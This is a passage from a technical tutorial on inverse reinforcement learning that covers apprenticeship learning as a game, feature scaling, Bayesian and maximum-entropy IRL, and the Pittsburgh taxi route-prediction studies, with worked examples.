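Later comparisons suggest that this matters on real roads. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) tested several methods on car journeys in a set of metropolitan areas. With a reward linear in the features, the max-margin approach reproduced 42.4% of journeys exactly, and Bayesian IRL and the maximum-entropy method each reproduced 45.2%. Travel time with hand-designed penalties reproduced 42.7%. Inconsistent experts aren't the only difficulty, because in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim found that maximum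 margin planning did much worse than most of its rivals on simulated grids even though the expert was optimal. They attributed this to the small number of demonstrations.

### Apprenticeship learning as a game

A drawback of Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is that a learner that matches a poor expert is also poor. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this limit by also asking the designer for the sign of each feature's weight. The designer defines every feature so that more of it is better, other things being equal, for example by using "avoids collisions" rather than "collides". The true weights are then never negative, and Syed and Schapire scale them to sum to 1.

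The learner now plays against an imaginary opponent. It chooses a policy, possibly a mixture, and the opponent chooses the weights that make this policy look worst beside the expert's. The learner wants the policy that achieves

v* = max over π of min over w of w·(μ(π) − μ_E).

Since the weights are shares of a fixed total, the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the expert is smallest. The learner therefore maximises its smallest lead.

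The value v* cannot be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then reply with the optimal policy for those weights, which no expert can beat.

Suppose the main road and the bridge are both good in the four-route example. The driver's feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5). Always taking route 1 gives (1, 0), which is 0.5 above the driver on the main road but 0.5 below on the bridge. Always taking route 3 gives (1, 1), which is 0.5 above the driver on both. The solution is to take route 3 every time, with v* = 0.5. Whatever weights the opponent chooses, the learner earns a reward of 1 per trip and the driver averages 0.5.

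Route 3 scores the maximum on both features, so the learner would have chosen it whatever the driver had done on the 20 trips. If the designer had declared the bridge bad, the learner would have taken route 1 every time, given the same trips. A wrong sign also voids the guarantee. If the true weights were 0.2 for the main road and −0.8 for the bridge, the driver would average −0.3 per trip and the learner −0.6.

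A designer who isn't sure whether a feature's weight should be positive or negative can list both the feature and its negative. If the learner then scores higher than the expert on "uses the bridge", it scores lower on "avoids the bridge", so v* falls to zero and the learner goes back to matching the expert.

### Multiplicative weights

Solving the game directly would need a table with a column for every deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire instead adapted an algorithm that Freund and Schapire had designed for very large games:

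1. Give all k features the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights and compute its feature expectations.
3. Convert the learner's lead on each feature i to a number between 0 and 1, g_i = ((1−γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4.
4. Multiply each weight by β raised to the power g_i, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)). Rescale the weights to sum to 1 and return to step 2.

After T rounds, the learner mixes the T policies in equal shares. Because β is less than 1, the features on which the learner is furthest ahead lose weight fastest, so the next plan concentrates on the features on which the learner is behind. In the four-route example, the weights start at (0.5, 0.5) and the planner picks route 3. The learner's lead is the same on both features, so the weights never change.

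A sufficient number of rounds is 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²), where ε′ is a third of the permitted shortfall if planning and estimation are exact. For 64 features and a scaled error of 0.1, this is about 17,000 rounds, against about 56,000 for the 2004 bound. The gap widens quickly because the new bound grows with ln k and the old one with k ln k. With 6,400 features, the bounds are about 35,500 and 8.6 million rounds. Part of the reduction comes from a less demanding target, since the learner only has to avoid falling behind on each individual feature, whereas Abbeel and Ng require the whole vector to be close in straight-line distance. Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of demonstrations also removes a factor of k that the 2004 bound included unnecessarily.

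They tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway, using three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove as fast as possible and was indifferent to collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Demonstrations | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
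| | 2004 projection method | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Multiplicative weights | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | 2004 projection method | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Multiplicative weights | medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Multiplicative weights | medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method copied both experts' faults, as its theory predicts. The new learner kept up the fast expert's speed, because slowing down would have left it behind the expert on that feature, but it had fewer than half as many collisions. When trained on the bad expert, it got the same results as with no expert, so its good driving in that case came from the signs of the features, which the designer had supplied.

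The game has stayed in use longer than the algorithm. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* uses a more general version of the game, which doesn't assume that the signs of the feature weights are known, as the common form of IRL methods. It obtains the classic methods by varying the allowed policies and the penalties.

### What happens when the features change scale

Also in 2007, Neu and Szepesvári, in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, objected that Abbeel and Ng's method requires more knowledge of the features than it appears to, because even with a complete list, the guarantee depends on the units in which the designer measures each feature.

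Their counterexample has two features, each with a true weight of √2/2. The expert's feature expectations are 0 on the first feature and some positive number m on the second. The learner gets −ε on the first and m on the second, so it is a distance ε from the expert. (The paper prints the learner's second value as 0, but the calculation only works if it equals the expert's.) Now suppose that the true reward measures the features in different units, which multiply the first by λ₁ and the second by λ₂. The values become

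expert: (√2/2) λ₂m

learner: (√2/2) (λ₂m − λ₁ε)

learner ÷ expert: 1 − (λ₁/λ₂)(ε/m).

With m = 1 and ε = 0.05, the learner earns 95% of what the expert earns if the two units agree (λ₁ = λ₂). If λ₁ is 20 times λ₂, the learner earns nothing, and if λ₁ is 100 times λ₂, the learner's value is −4 times the expert's. The ratio of the learner's value to the expert's has no lower limit, even though the learner remains equally close to the expert by the algorithm's measure.

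This doesn't contradict the 2004 theorem, which covers only weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. A true reward that counts the first feature 100 times over has a weight of about 71 in the learner's units, far outside that limit. The learner would be safe in any units only if it matched the expert's feature expectations exactly. The objection is that a designer can't know whether the limit holds without knowing roughly how much the expert cares about each feature, and the algorithm was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

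Neu and Szepesvári's alternative compares actions instead of feature expectations. The learner still has a reward w·φ, and from it computes Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where a larger β (unrelated to the β above) makes the best action more dominant. The weights are adjusted to minimise

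J = Σ_s μ̂(s) Σ_a (π_w(a|s) − π̂_E(a|s))²,

where μ̂(s) is the share of the expert's time spent in state s, and π̂_E(a|s) is how often the expert took action a there.

To minimize J by gradient descent, the learner needs the derivative of Q*(s, a) with respect to each weight. Except at isolated kinks, this derivative is a feature expectation, the expected discounted count of that feature after taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. An ordinary gradient step depends on the units of the weights, so Neu and Szepesvári use the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes. In the limit of very small steps, the natural gradient produces the same sequence of policies however the designer scales or recombines the features.

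They tested the idea on a 10 by 10 grid with five features. In one condition they mixed the features with a random matrix, so some weights could still reproduce the true reward exactly. In another they added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, so no weights could. The table gives the average squared disagreement with the expert's policy.

| Features | Natural gradient | Plain gradient | 2004 max-margin method |
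|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Noisy | 0.0163 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The comparison favours the gradient methods in one respect, since they minimise disagreement with the expert's policy and Abbeel and Ng's method doesn't try to. Even so, noise raised the max-margin error fivefold and roughly tripled the natural-gradient error, which stayed small. But the noisy features were still correlated with the true ones, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when a feature is missing. Ziebart and colleagues note that when a method matches actions, the search can get stuck in a local optimum and the result carries no guarantee about the reward the learner will earn.

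Neu and Szepesvári (2008) later extended the scaling objection to maximum margin planning and to Syed and Schapire's algorithm in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They exempted their own method and the maximum-entropy method, which both compare probability distributions. They then used all these methods to learn to parse sentences, treating each partial parse tree as a state and each grammar rule as an action. Maximum margin planning, action matching and maximum entropy did significantly better than the projection and multiplicative-weights methods. Scaling probably didn't cause this difference, because parsing features are naturally 0 or 1. Neu and Szepesvári also left out the policy mixing that the two weaker methods' guarantees rely on. Maximum margin planning may have done well here because each training sentence has one correct tree, whereas a commuter can have two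 favourite routes.

### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), infer a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. They start with a prior over reward functions and assume that the expert is exponentially more likely to take an action the higher its Q* value. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior, the probability of each reward given the demonstrations. An occasional bad action makes a reward less probable without ruling it out. The posterior has no simple formula, so they sample from it with a random walk through the space of rewards. A learner can then plan for the average of the sampled rewards, which minimises its expected loss because a policy's value is linear in the reward.

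The average reward can still conflict with the demonstrations. Choi and Kim give an example with five states in a row, where the expert always tries to move right, towards the largest reward. The average reward makes it optimal to stay in the first state, even when the prior is centred on the true rewards. They recommend using the single most probable reward instead, and prove that several earlier methods do this under particular assumptions. Maximum margin planning without its loss term, for example, corresponds to a Gaussian prior, which treats large weights as improbable. The scale of a feature then affects how much it is assumed to matter. A designer who codes the bridge as 0.1 instead of 1, without changing the prior, assumes that the driver probably cares a tenth as much about it.

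## 2008: Ziebart's maximum-entropy method and the taxi data

A learner can match an expert's feature expectations and still behave very differently from the expert. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could reproduce both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, when it drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

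With only four routes, we can list every behaviour that matches. Suppose the learner takes route 3 on a share q of its trips. It must take routes 1 and 2 on 0.5 − q each, so that the main road and the bridge each come to 0.5. That leaves q for route 4. Any q from 0 to 0.5 works. The driver's q is 0.05. The projection method ended at q = 0.5 when it started from route 4, and would have ended at q = 0 if it had started from route 1.

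Many probability distributions over paths can match the expert's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy.

### What entropy measures

The entropy of a distribution P over paths ζ is

H(P) = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ).

The quantity −log P(ζ) measures how surprising path ζ is. It is zero for a certain path and large for an improbable one, and entropy is its average under P. A driver who always takes the same route has an entropy of 0, and one who picks evenly among N routes has the maximum, log N. In the four-route example, using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 for the projection method's even mixture of routes 3 and 4, 1.02 for the driver's own habits, and 1.39 for an even spread over all four routes. The even spread has q = 0.25,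 so it too matches the driver's feature expectations.

The preference for high entropy comes from a principle Jaynes published in 1957. Any matching distribution with lower entropy favours some paths over others in ways the feature counts don't require. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), gives the more practical reason that maximising entropy minimises the worst-case prediction loss. Suppose a forecaster who knows only the driver's two averages assigns a probability to each route, and the loss is −log of the probability given to the route the driver takes. Assigning 25% to each route gives a loss of 1.39 per trip, whatever the driver's q is. Assigning 45%, 45%, 5% and 5% gives an average loss of 1.02 if the driver behaves that way, but 3.00 if the driver alternates between routes 3 and 4.

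Maximum entropy is therefore a cautious guess made in ignorance of q. It is not a finding that people spread themselves evenly over routes.

### Deriving the exponential form

The problem is to choose P(ζ) for every path so as to

maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

Here f(ζ) is the feature count of a path and f̃ is its average over the expert's trips. The derivation below assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, as on a road map. The 2008 paper uses an approximation for random outcomes, which Ziebart's thesis replaced. Shahryari and Doshi (2017) write out the steps of the derivation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*.

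They use Lagrange multipliers, a standard way of maximising something under constraints. Each constraint gets a number, its multiplier, and the objective and constraints go into one function:

L = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + η(Σ P(ζ) − 1).

There is one multiplier θ_k per feature, and η belongs to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, a small change in the probability of any path leaves L unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is zero:

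−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + η = 0.

Solving for the probability gives P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) × exp(η − 1). The second factor is the same for every path, and its only job is to make the probabilities sum to 1. Writing it as 1/Z(θ) gives the result:

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all paths.

Z(θ) is the partition function, a term from physics. Two paths with the same θ·f(ζ) are equally likely, and a path whose θ·f(ζ) is one unit higher is e (about 2.72) times as likely. So θ·f(ζ) acts as the path's reward, and the multipliers θ are the reward weights.

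To check that P has the highest entropy, take any other distribution Q that matches the expert's feature expectations. The average surprise, −log P(ζ), over Q's paths is log Z(θ) − θ·f̃. This depends on Q only through its feature expectations, which P shares, so it equals P's own average, H(P). A distribution's entropy can never exceed its average surprise under another distribution's probabilities, so H(Q) ≤ H(P). This also explains why the cautious forecaster's average surprise is 1.39 whatever the driver does.

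Abbeel and Ng assumed a reward linear in the features and showed that matching the features was then enough. Osa and colleagues point out that in Ziebart and colleagues' method, the reward is linear because of the feature-matching constraint. The choice of features matters just as much in both methods. If a designer leaves out the school, the formula gives it no weight, even though the designer never claimed that the driver is indifferent to it.

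Gammelli and colleagues misleadingly introduce the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions. The distribution in their own equations is over paths, and the method returns a single set of weights, unlike Bayesian IRL.

### Fitting the weights

The derivation gives the form of the distribution but not the values of θ. Ziebart and colleagues find them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed trips most probable. Taking the logarithm of the formula and averaging over the expert's trips gives

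L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ).

The derivative of log Z(θ) with respect to θ_k is Σ f_k(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), which is the learner's average count of feature k. The gradient is then

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

or the expert's feature counts minus the learner's. If the learner uses the bridge less than the driver does, the weight on the bridge goes up. The adjustments stop when the two sets of counts are equal, which is the constraint the derivation started from. Maximising entropy subject to matching and maximising the likelihood of the trips are thus the same problem. Because the counts match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee carries over, as Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey point out in a short abstract also titled *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

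When each action has only one possible outcome, every local maximum of L(θ) is a global maximum, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a lower peak, though it can in action matching.

Matching the averages exactly can be a bad idea when they come from a small sample. The driver took route 3 once in 20 trips. Without that trip, the learner would have had to give route 3 a probability of zero. No finite weights can do that, so the search would have pushed some weight towards minus infinity. The learner can avoid this by allowing each average to be off by a set margin. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that this is equivalent to maximising the likelihood with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which is heavier for weights whose averages are less certain.

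### The four routes, with and without the school

With two features, the search stops at its starting point, θ = (0, 0). At that point, every route has exp(0) = 1, so Z = 4 and each route gets a probability of 25%. Under these probabilities, half the trips use the main road and half cross the bridge, as in the driver's data, so the gradient is zero. In the fitted model, the driver is indifferent to both features and picks routes at random, although 18 of the 20 actual trips used just two of the four routes.

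Now add the school as a third feature. The driver's average on it is 0.05, against 0.25 for the learner, so the fit has to change. The weights follow from comparing each route with route 4, which has none of the features and therefore a reward of zero:

route 1 ÷ route 4: exp(θ₁) = 9, so θ₁ = 2.20

route 2 ÷ route 4: exp(θ₂) = 9, so θ₂ = 2.20

route 3 ÷ route 4: exp(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) = 1, so θ₃ = −4.39.

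The learner now takes the four routes on 45%, 45%, 5% and 5% of trips, exactly like the driver. Any method that matched all three averages would produce these shares, whether or not it maximized entropy, because the three averages and the requirement that the shares sum to 1 allow only one set of shares for four routes.

Adding the school feature raised the weights on the main road and the bridge from 0 to 2.20. The driver likes both, but the only route that combines them also passes the school. Because the driver avoids that route, each is used on only half of all trips, and the model without the school feature gives both a weight of 0, as if the driver were indifferent to them. Omitting the school had therefore also distorted the weights of the features that the designer did include. An engineer who used the two-feature weights in a town with no school on the way would plan for a driver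 with no preference for the main road or the bridge.

The exact fit doesn't prove that the school is the reason. The school feature equals 1 only on route 3, but a feature for "uses both the main road and the bridge" would too. A driver who dislikes that combination because of the traffic would produce the same 20 trips and the same weights.

The next table compares the learners when they are given only the first two features. In the last column, the true reward is computed from the three fitted weights, so routes 1 and 2 each have a reward of 2.20 and routes 3 and 4 have a reward of 0.

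| | Trips past the school | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 5% | 1.98 |
| Maximum entropy | 25% | 1.10 |
| Projection method, started from route 4 | 50% | 0 |
| Projection method, started from route 1 | 0% | 2.20 |
| Syed and Schapire's game, both features declared good | 100% | 0 |

Maximum margin planning returned zero weights on these trips, so all the routes tie and the planner's choice depends on how it breaks ties. Neu and Szepesvári's action matching also gives each route 25%, because it uses the same exponential formula when a trip is a single choice.

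Maximum entropy does better than the projection method's unlucky start and worse than its lucky one. It sits in the middle of the range that the two listed features allow, and no other feature told it which way to lean. Its shortfall of 0.88 comes entirely from the school: it drives past on an extra 20% of trips, at a cost of 4.39 each time. (A general bound on this kind of loss followed in 2018.)

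The game's result is worse than it looks, because the designer got the signs of the weights right. The main road and the bridge both have true weights of 2.20, and the learner beats the driver on both, but it earns nothing because it does so by passing the school every day.

### Counting visits without listing paths

Z(θ) is a sum over all paths. This is easy to compute for four routes, but on a real road network the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid enumerating them by making two passes over the network. The version in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, for trips with a known destination, is easier to follow.

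The backward pass computes Z(s), the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from state s to the destination. At the destination itself Z is 1. Everywhere else,

Z(s) = Σ_a exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′),

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state it leads to. The share of the total that begins with a given action is the probability of taking it:

P(a|s) = exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(s).

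The four routes can be represented as a small network. The driver first picks the main road or a back road. On either road, the driver then reaches a second junction and chooses whether to cross the bridge. The school is on the street from the main road to the bridge. With the three fitted weights, the main road contributes a factor of exp(2.20) = 9, the bridge another 9, and the school exp(−4.39) = 1/81.

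At the junction on the main road, skipping the bridge contributes 1 and crossing it contributes 9 × 1/81 = 1/9, so Z = 10/9. At the junction on the back road, skipping the bridge contributes 1 and crossing it contributes 9, so Z = 10. At the start, Z = 9 × 10/9 + 1 × 10 = 20. The driver therefore takes the main road with probability 10/20 = 50%. The driver then crosses the bridge with probability (1/9) ÷ (10/9) = 10% after the main road and 9/10 = 90% after the back road.

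The forward pass starts with one visit at the origin and passes it along in these proportions, adding up visits wherever streets meet. Half a visit reaches each junction. Of the half on the main road, 10% goes on past the school, which gives 0.05 visits per trip. Multiplying the expected visits to each state by that state's features and adding up gives the learner's feature counts, which is all the gradient needs. The learner then adjusts the weights and runs both passes again. (Anyone programming this from the 2008 algorithm listing should know that its forward step has the indices of the two states the wrong way round.)

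Transport researchers use the same recursion in recursive logit, a model of route choice. A traveller chooses one road link at a time, and the probability of choosing each link depends on the value of what lies beyond it. According to *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), a key computational difference is that maximum-entropy IRL repeats the backward step until the values settle, while recursive logit solves a system of linear equations. This works because the equation for Z(s) is linear in the unknown Z's. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of both literatures, confirms that the two models share the recursion under stated assumptions.

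Loops in the road network can make the sum of path weights infinite. Suppose that two different ways round the block lead back to the same junction, each with a reward of −0.5. Since exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, each further lap multiplies the total weight of the looping paths by about 1.21, so the sum grows without limit even though every lap has a negative reward. Ziebart and colleagues note that the sum stays finite for the reward weights that best fit a set of trips of finite length. In their experiments, they also restricted the learner to a fixed set of reasonably good paths, mainly for speed, which excluded most loops.

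### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, at all times of day. The drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience and covered over 100,000 miles in more than 3,000 hours. The researchers fitted the traces to the road map and split them wherever a cab stood still for long enough, which produced about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too roundabout, trained on a fifth of the rest (about 1,850 trips), and tested on the other 7,403.

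The road network had over 300,000 states, one per road segment, and 900,000 actions, one per possible move at an intersection. Each trip had its own destination, where negative reward stopped accumulating, but all trips shared one set of weights. Each path had 22 features: the miles it covered by road type, speed band and number of lanes, and the number of times it went straight on, left, right, hard left and hard right.

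The models predicted the route of each test trip from its origin and destination. The first column of results is the average percentage of distance that the predicted and actual routes shared. The second is the percentage of trips where they shared at least 90% of the distance.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
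| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action-based | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The action-based model gives each move a probability based on the value of the best route that follows it, as the Bayesian and action-matching methods of 2007 do. Its second row uses the same learned weights but predicts the best route under them. Maximum entropy's improvement over every other model was statistically significant at the 1% level.

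Most of the improvement over the fastest route did not depend on entropy, though. Learning the weights with the action-based model already raised the match from 72.38% to 77.74%, and maximum entropy added about one more percentage point. The later Google Maps comparison, in which the maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods tied, also suggests that the choice between these two ways of fitting weights has a small effect on the single best guess. The gap in log probability is more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gave the typical path nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did. (The paper is inconsistent about whether it computed this measure on the training or the test trips.)

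The learned costs look sensible. Ziebart and colleagues expressed them in seconds and found a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which discourages routes made of many short streets. But the costs of single features need careful interpretation, because every mile belongs to one road type, one speed band and one lane category. Adding a second per mile to every road type and subtracting one from every speed band wouldn't change the cost of any path. So we can't tell from the trips alone how much of a driver's dislike of small streets is due to their type and how much to their speed limit.

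Because the model gives probabilities, it can also guess where a cab is going. If the driver has gone from A to B, Bayes' theorem makes the probability of a destination proportional to

P(destination) × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination),

where each Z sums exp(reward) over all the paths between two points. The ratio is small for places that the driver could have reached more cheaply by setting off in another direction. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, predictions made after a tenth of a trip were 6.70 km off on average, compared with 7.74 km for the best version of Predestination, an earlier system that assumed drivers head for their goal efficiently. The two were about level at 60% and 80% of the way.

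### Label bias and its opposite

The action-based model did worse partly because of how it divides up probability. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B. At the first fork, path 3 goes one way, and paths 1 and 2 go the other way together before separating. The action-based model compares only the best route on each side, and these are equally good, so path 3 gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the return trip from B to A, the forks come in a different order and the probabilities change, although the paths are the same. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third in either direction, because its backward pass adds up all the paths beyond a fork, so a side with two paths gets twice the probability of a side with one.

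Researchers who label sequences of words had already named this effect label bias. It can make the worst path the most probable. Suppose that paths 1 and 2 each have a reward of 0.2 and path 3 has 0. The action-based model sends 55% of drivers towards paths 1 and 2, where they split evenly, so each of those paths gets about 27% and path 3 gets 45%. A learner that uses this model to infer rewards from behaviour will misjudge the rewards of a driver who simply prefers the better paths. In the maximum-entropy model, a path with a higher reward always has a higher probability.

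Giving equally good paths equal probability can also lead to wrong predictions. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with an online experiment in which participants chose a path around an obstacle in the middle of a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more good paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The exponential model treats all four paths as separate options, so it predicts that the share going left will drop to 23%, but 41% went left. The second group had only 37 people, but the difference from the prediction was statistically significant. People apparently regarded the three paths on the right as variations on one option.

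The same thing can happen to the four routes. Suppose a new edition of the map adds a side street that splits route 3 into two versions with identical features. The driver's habits and the two averages stay the same, but the learner now counts route 3 twice. To keep each average at 50%, it has to lower the weights on the main road and the bridge from 0 to −0.35, and the predicted share of trips past the school rises from 25% to 29%. The driver, who in fact likes both the main road and the bridge, now appears to dislike them rather than to be indifferent, only because the map changed.

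Bobu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each path's exponential weight by a measure of how many other paths have similar features. Their model predicted 47.5% for the left side, which was consistent with the data. On the four routes, it would count the two versions of route 3 as one and restore the even split. However, it judges similarity by the listed features. If only one version went past the school, a model that listed only the main road and the bridge would still treat the two as the same option. Transport researchers have worked on overlapping routes for decades, and Tran and colleagues describe several corrections, including versions of recursive logit that treat similar alternatives as closer substitutes. They warn that shared roads, a traveller's lasting habits and congestion all make choices correlated, and that a model can predict well without distinguishing these causes.

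### What the 22 features left out

The features described only the roads themselves. In their conclusion, Ziebart and colleagues called this a small feature space and said they planned to add context such as time of day and weather. They also wanted features for regions and particular roads, which could explain why drivers avoid one road only at rush hour, or a steep road only in winter.

They had evidence that conditions such as the time of day and the weather affect which route drivers choose. For *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, they asked 21 students who drove regularly in the city to choose among routes between familiar places in six situations, such as the morning rush hour or just after snowfall. For one pair of places with seven routes, no route was the favourite of more than eight students in any situation, and only six students chose the same route in all six. The taxi drivers rated how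 strongly different factors influenced their own route choices on a scale from 1 to 5. Accidents averaged 4.50, construction 4.42, the time of day 4.31, sporting events 4.27 and weather 3.62.

The maximum-entropy model treats all of this as randomness. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart and colleagues write that demonstrated behaviour may be suboptimal, "at least for the features observed by the learner". The model's 22 features don't include crashes, so when a cab driver leaves the interstate to avoid one, the detour is treated as a mistake. The model allows for such mistakes, which is an advantage over methods that need the expert to be nearly optimal, but it still counts the trip as mild evidence that cab drivers dislike the interstate.

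For the second taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues added accidents, congestion and closures from a traffic service that they checked every 15 minutes. They also duplicated the road features for different times of day and for weekdays and weekends, so that "interstate at rush hour" could have its own weight. They left out weather and sporting events. With these additions, the model correctly predicted 93.2% of 55,725 decisions at intersections, compared with 91.0% without them and 86.2% for the best model based on the roads just travelled.

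On whole routes, the new model matched 82.6% of the distance, up from 78.79% in the first study. The second study also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20% and gave each road segment its own feature, so the whole increase can't be credited to context.

These individual features were meant to capture unmeasured qualities that make a road attractive or unattractive. In the four-route example, a feature for the street outside the school would equal 1 on route 3 and 0 on the other routes. It would get the same weight as the school feature, −4.39, and the learner would reproduce the driver's habits without any representation of schools. With hundreds of thousands of such features, a model could memorise its training trips, so Ziebart and colleagues penalised the squares of the weights.

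But a weight attached to one street gives the learner no information about any other. If a second school opened across town, the learner would send cars past it until it had seen enough drivers avoid it, whereas a weight on schools would apply from the first day. Tran and colleagues make a similar point about planning, where a reward that reproduces present behaviour may not predict how drivers will respond to a toll or a road closure. In their 2026 review, they found that there was still limited evidence from actual interventions and from moving a learned model to a different network.

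## 2010: Maximum causal entropy for random outcomes

On the Pittsburgh road map, a left turn from a given street always leads to the same next street, so the taxi model didn't have to include random outcomes. But a helicopter pilot can't predict the next gust, and a driver leaving home can't tell whether a level crossing will be open. The 2008 paper included a formula for random outcomes, but within a year Ziebart and colleagues were calling it approximate, and it predicts behaviour badly when chance matters.

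### A gamble at the level crossing

Suppose a driver can choose between two roads. One always takes the same time and has a reward of 0. The other goes over a level crossing and has a reward of 5 if the crossing is open and −5 if it is closed. The two cases are equally likely, and the driver finds out only on arrival, when it is too late to turn back. Both roads have an expected reward of 0.

The 2008 formula multiplies each path's exponential weight by the probability of the random outcomes along it. The probability of an action is then proportional to the average of exp(reward) over what might follow:

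certain road: exp(0) = 1

crossing: 0.5 × exp(5) + 0.5 × exp(−5) = 74.2

The model therefore predicts that the driver will take the crossing on 74.2 ÷ 75.2 = 98.7% of mornings. Almost all of the 74.2 comes from the lucky outcome, so the prediction would still be 98.7% if a closed crossing had a reward of −500 instead of −5.

Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the probability into the exponent. Multiplying a path's weight by 0.5 is the same as subtracting log 2, or 0.69, from its reward. So the model treats an open crossing as something the driver can choose by giving up 0.69 of the reward, leaving a net reward of 4.31.

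Ziebart and colleagues based the formula on the assumption that chance settles the outcome of every action in advance. Each set of outcomes then gives an ordinary deterministic problem with its own partition function Z, and the model averages over these problems. To make the calculation tractable, they also assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every set of outcomes. In the example, however, Z varies from 1 + exp(5) = 149.4 when the crossing is open to 1 + exp(−5) = 1.007 when it is closed.

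Dropping the assumption brings the prediction back to 50%, but for the wrong reason. The model now predicts that the driver takes the crossing on 99.3% of the days when it is open and 0.7% of the days when it is closed, as if the driver knew before leaving home whether it was open.

These errors also distort the weights. Suppose the driver takes the crossing on half of all mornings, and the learner has one feature, the minutes saved, which is 5 or −5 for the crossing and 0 for the other road. The 2008 formula predicts the crossing more than half the time for any weight other than 0, so the learner sets the weight to 0, as if the driver didn't care about time. But these choices are consistent with any weight, because both roads save zero minutes on average.

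### Entropy without the luck

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) solved the problem by changing which entropy the learner maximises. A path can be unpredictable because of the driver's choices or their random outcomes. The entropy of a distribution over paths includes both sources of uncertainty, so a learner that maximises it is biased towards actions with unpredictable results.

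The level crossing shows the size of this bias. The three possible paths are the certain road, the open crossing and the closed crossing. The average number of minutes saved is zero however often the driver takes the crossing, so matching that feature doesn't restrict the choice. Path entropy is highest when all three paths are equally likely, which means taking the crossing on two thirds of mornings. Maximizing path entropy favors the crossing only because it has two possible outcomes.

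Causal entropy counts only the surprise in the actions, each judged by what has already happened:

H = Σ_t E[−log P(a_t | s₁, …, s_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1})].

Causal entropy conditions each action only on states up to the present one, s_t. Ordinary conditional entropy would also condition on later states, so the decision to drive to the crossing could depend on the crossing's state. In a Markov decision process whose features are summed over steps, the present state is the only part of the history that matters, so each term becomes −log π(a_t|s_t). The transition probabilities keep their true values. In the example, causal entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the driver takes each road half the time.

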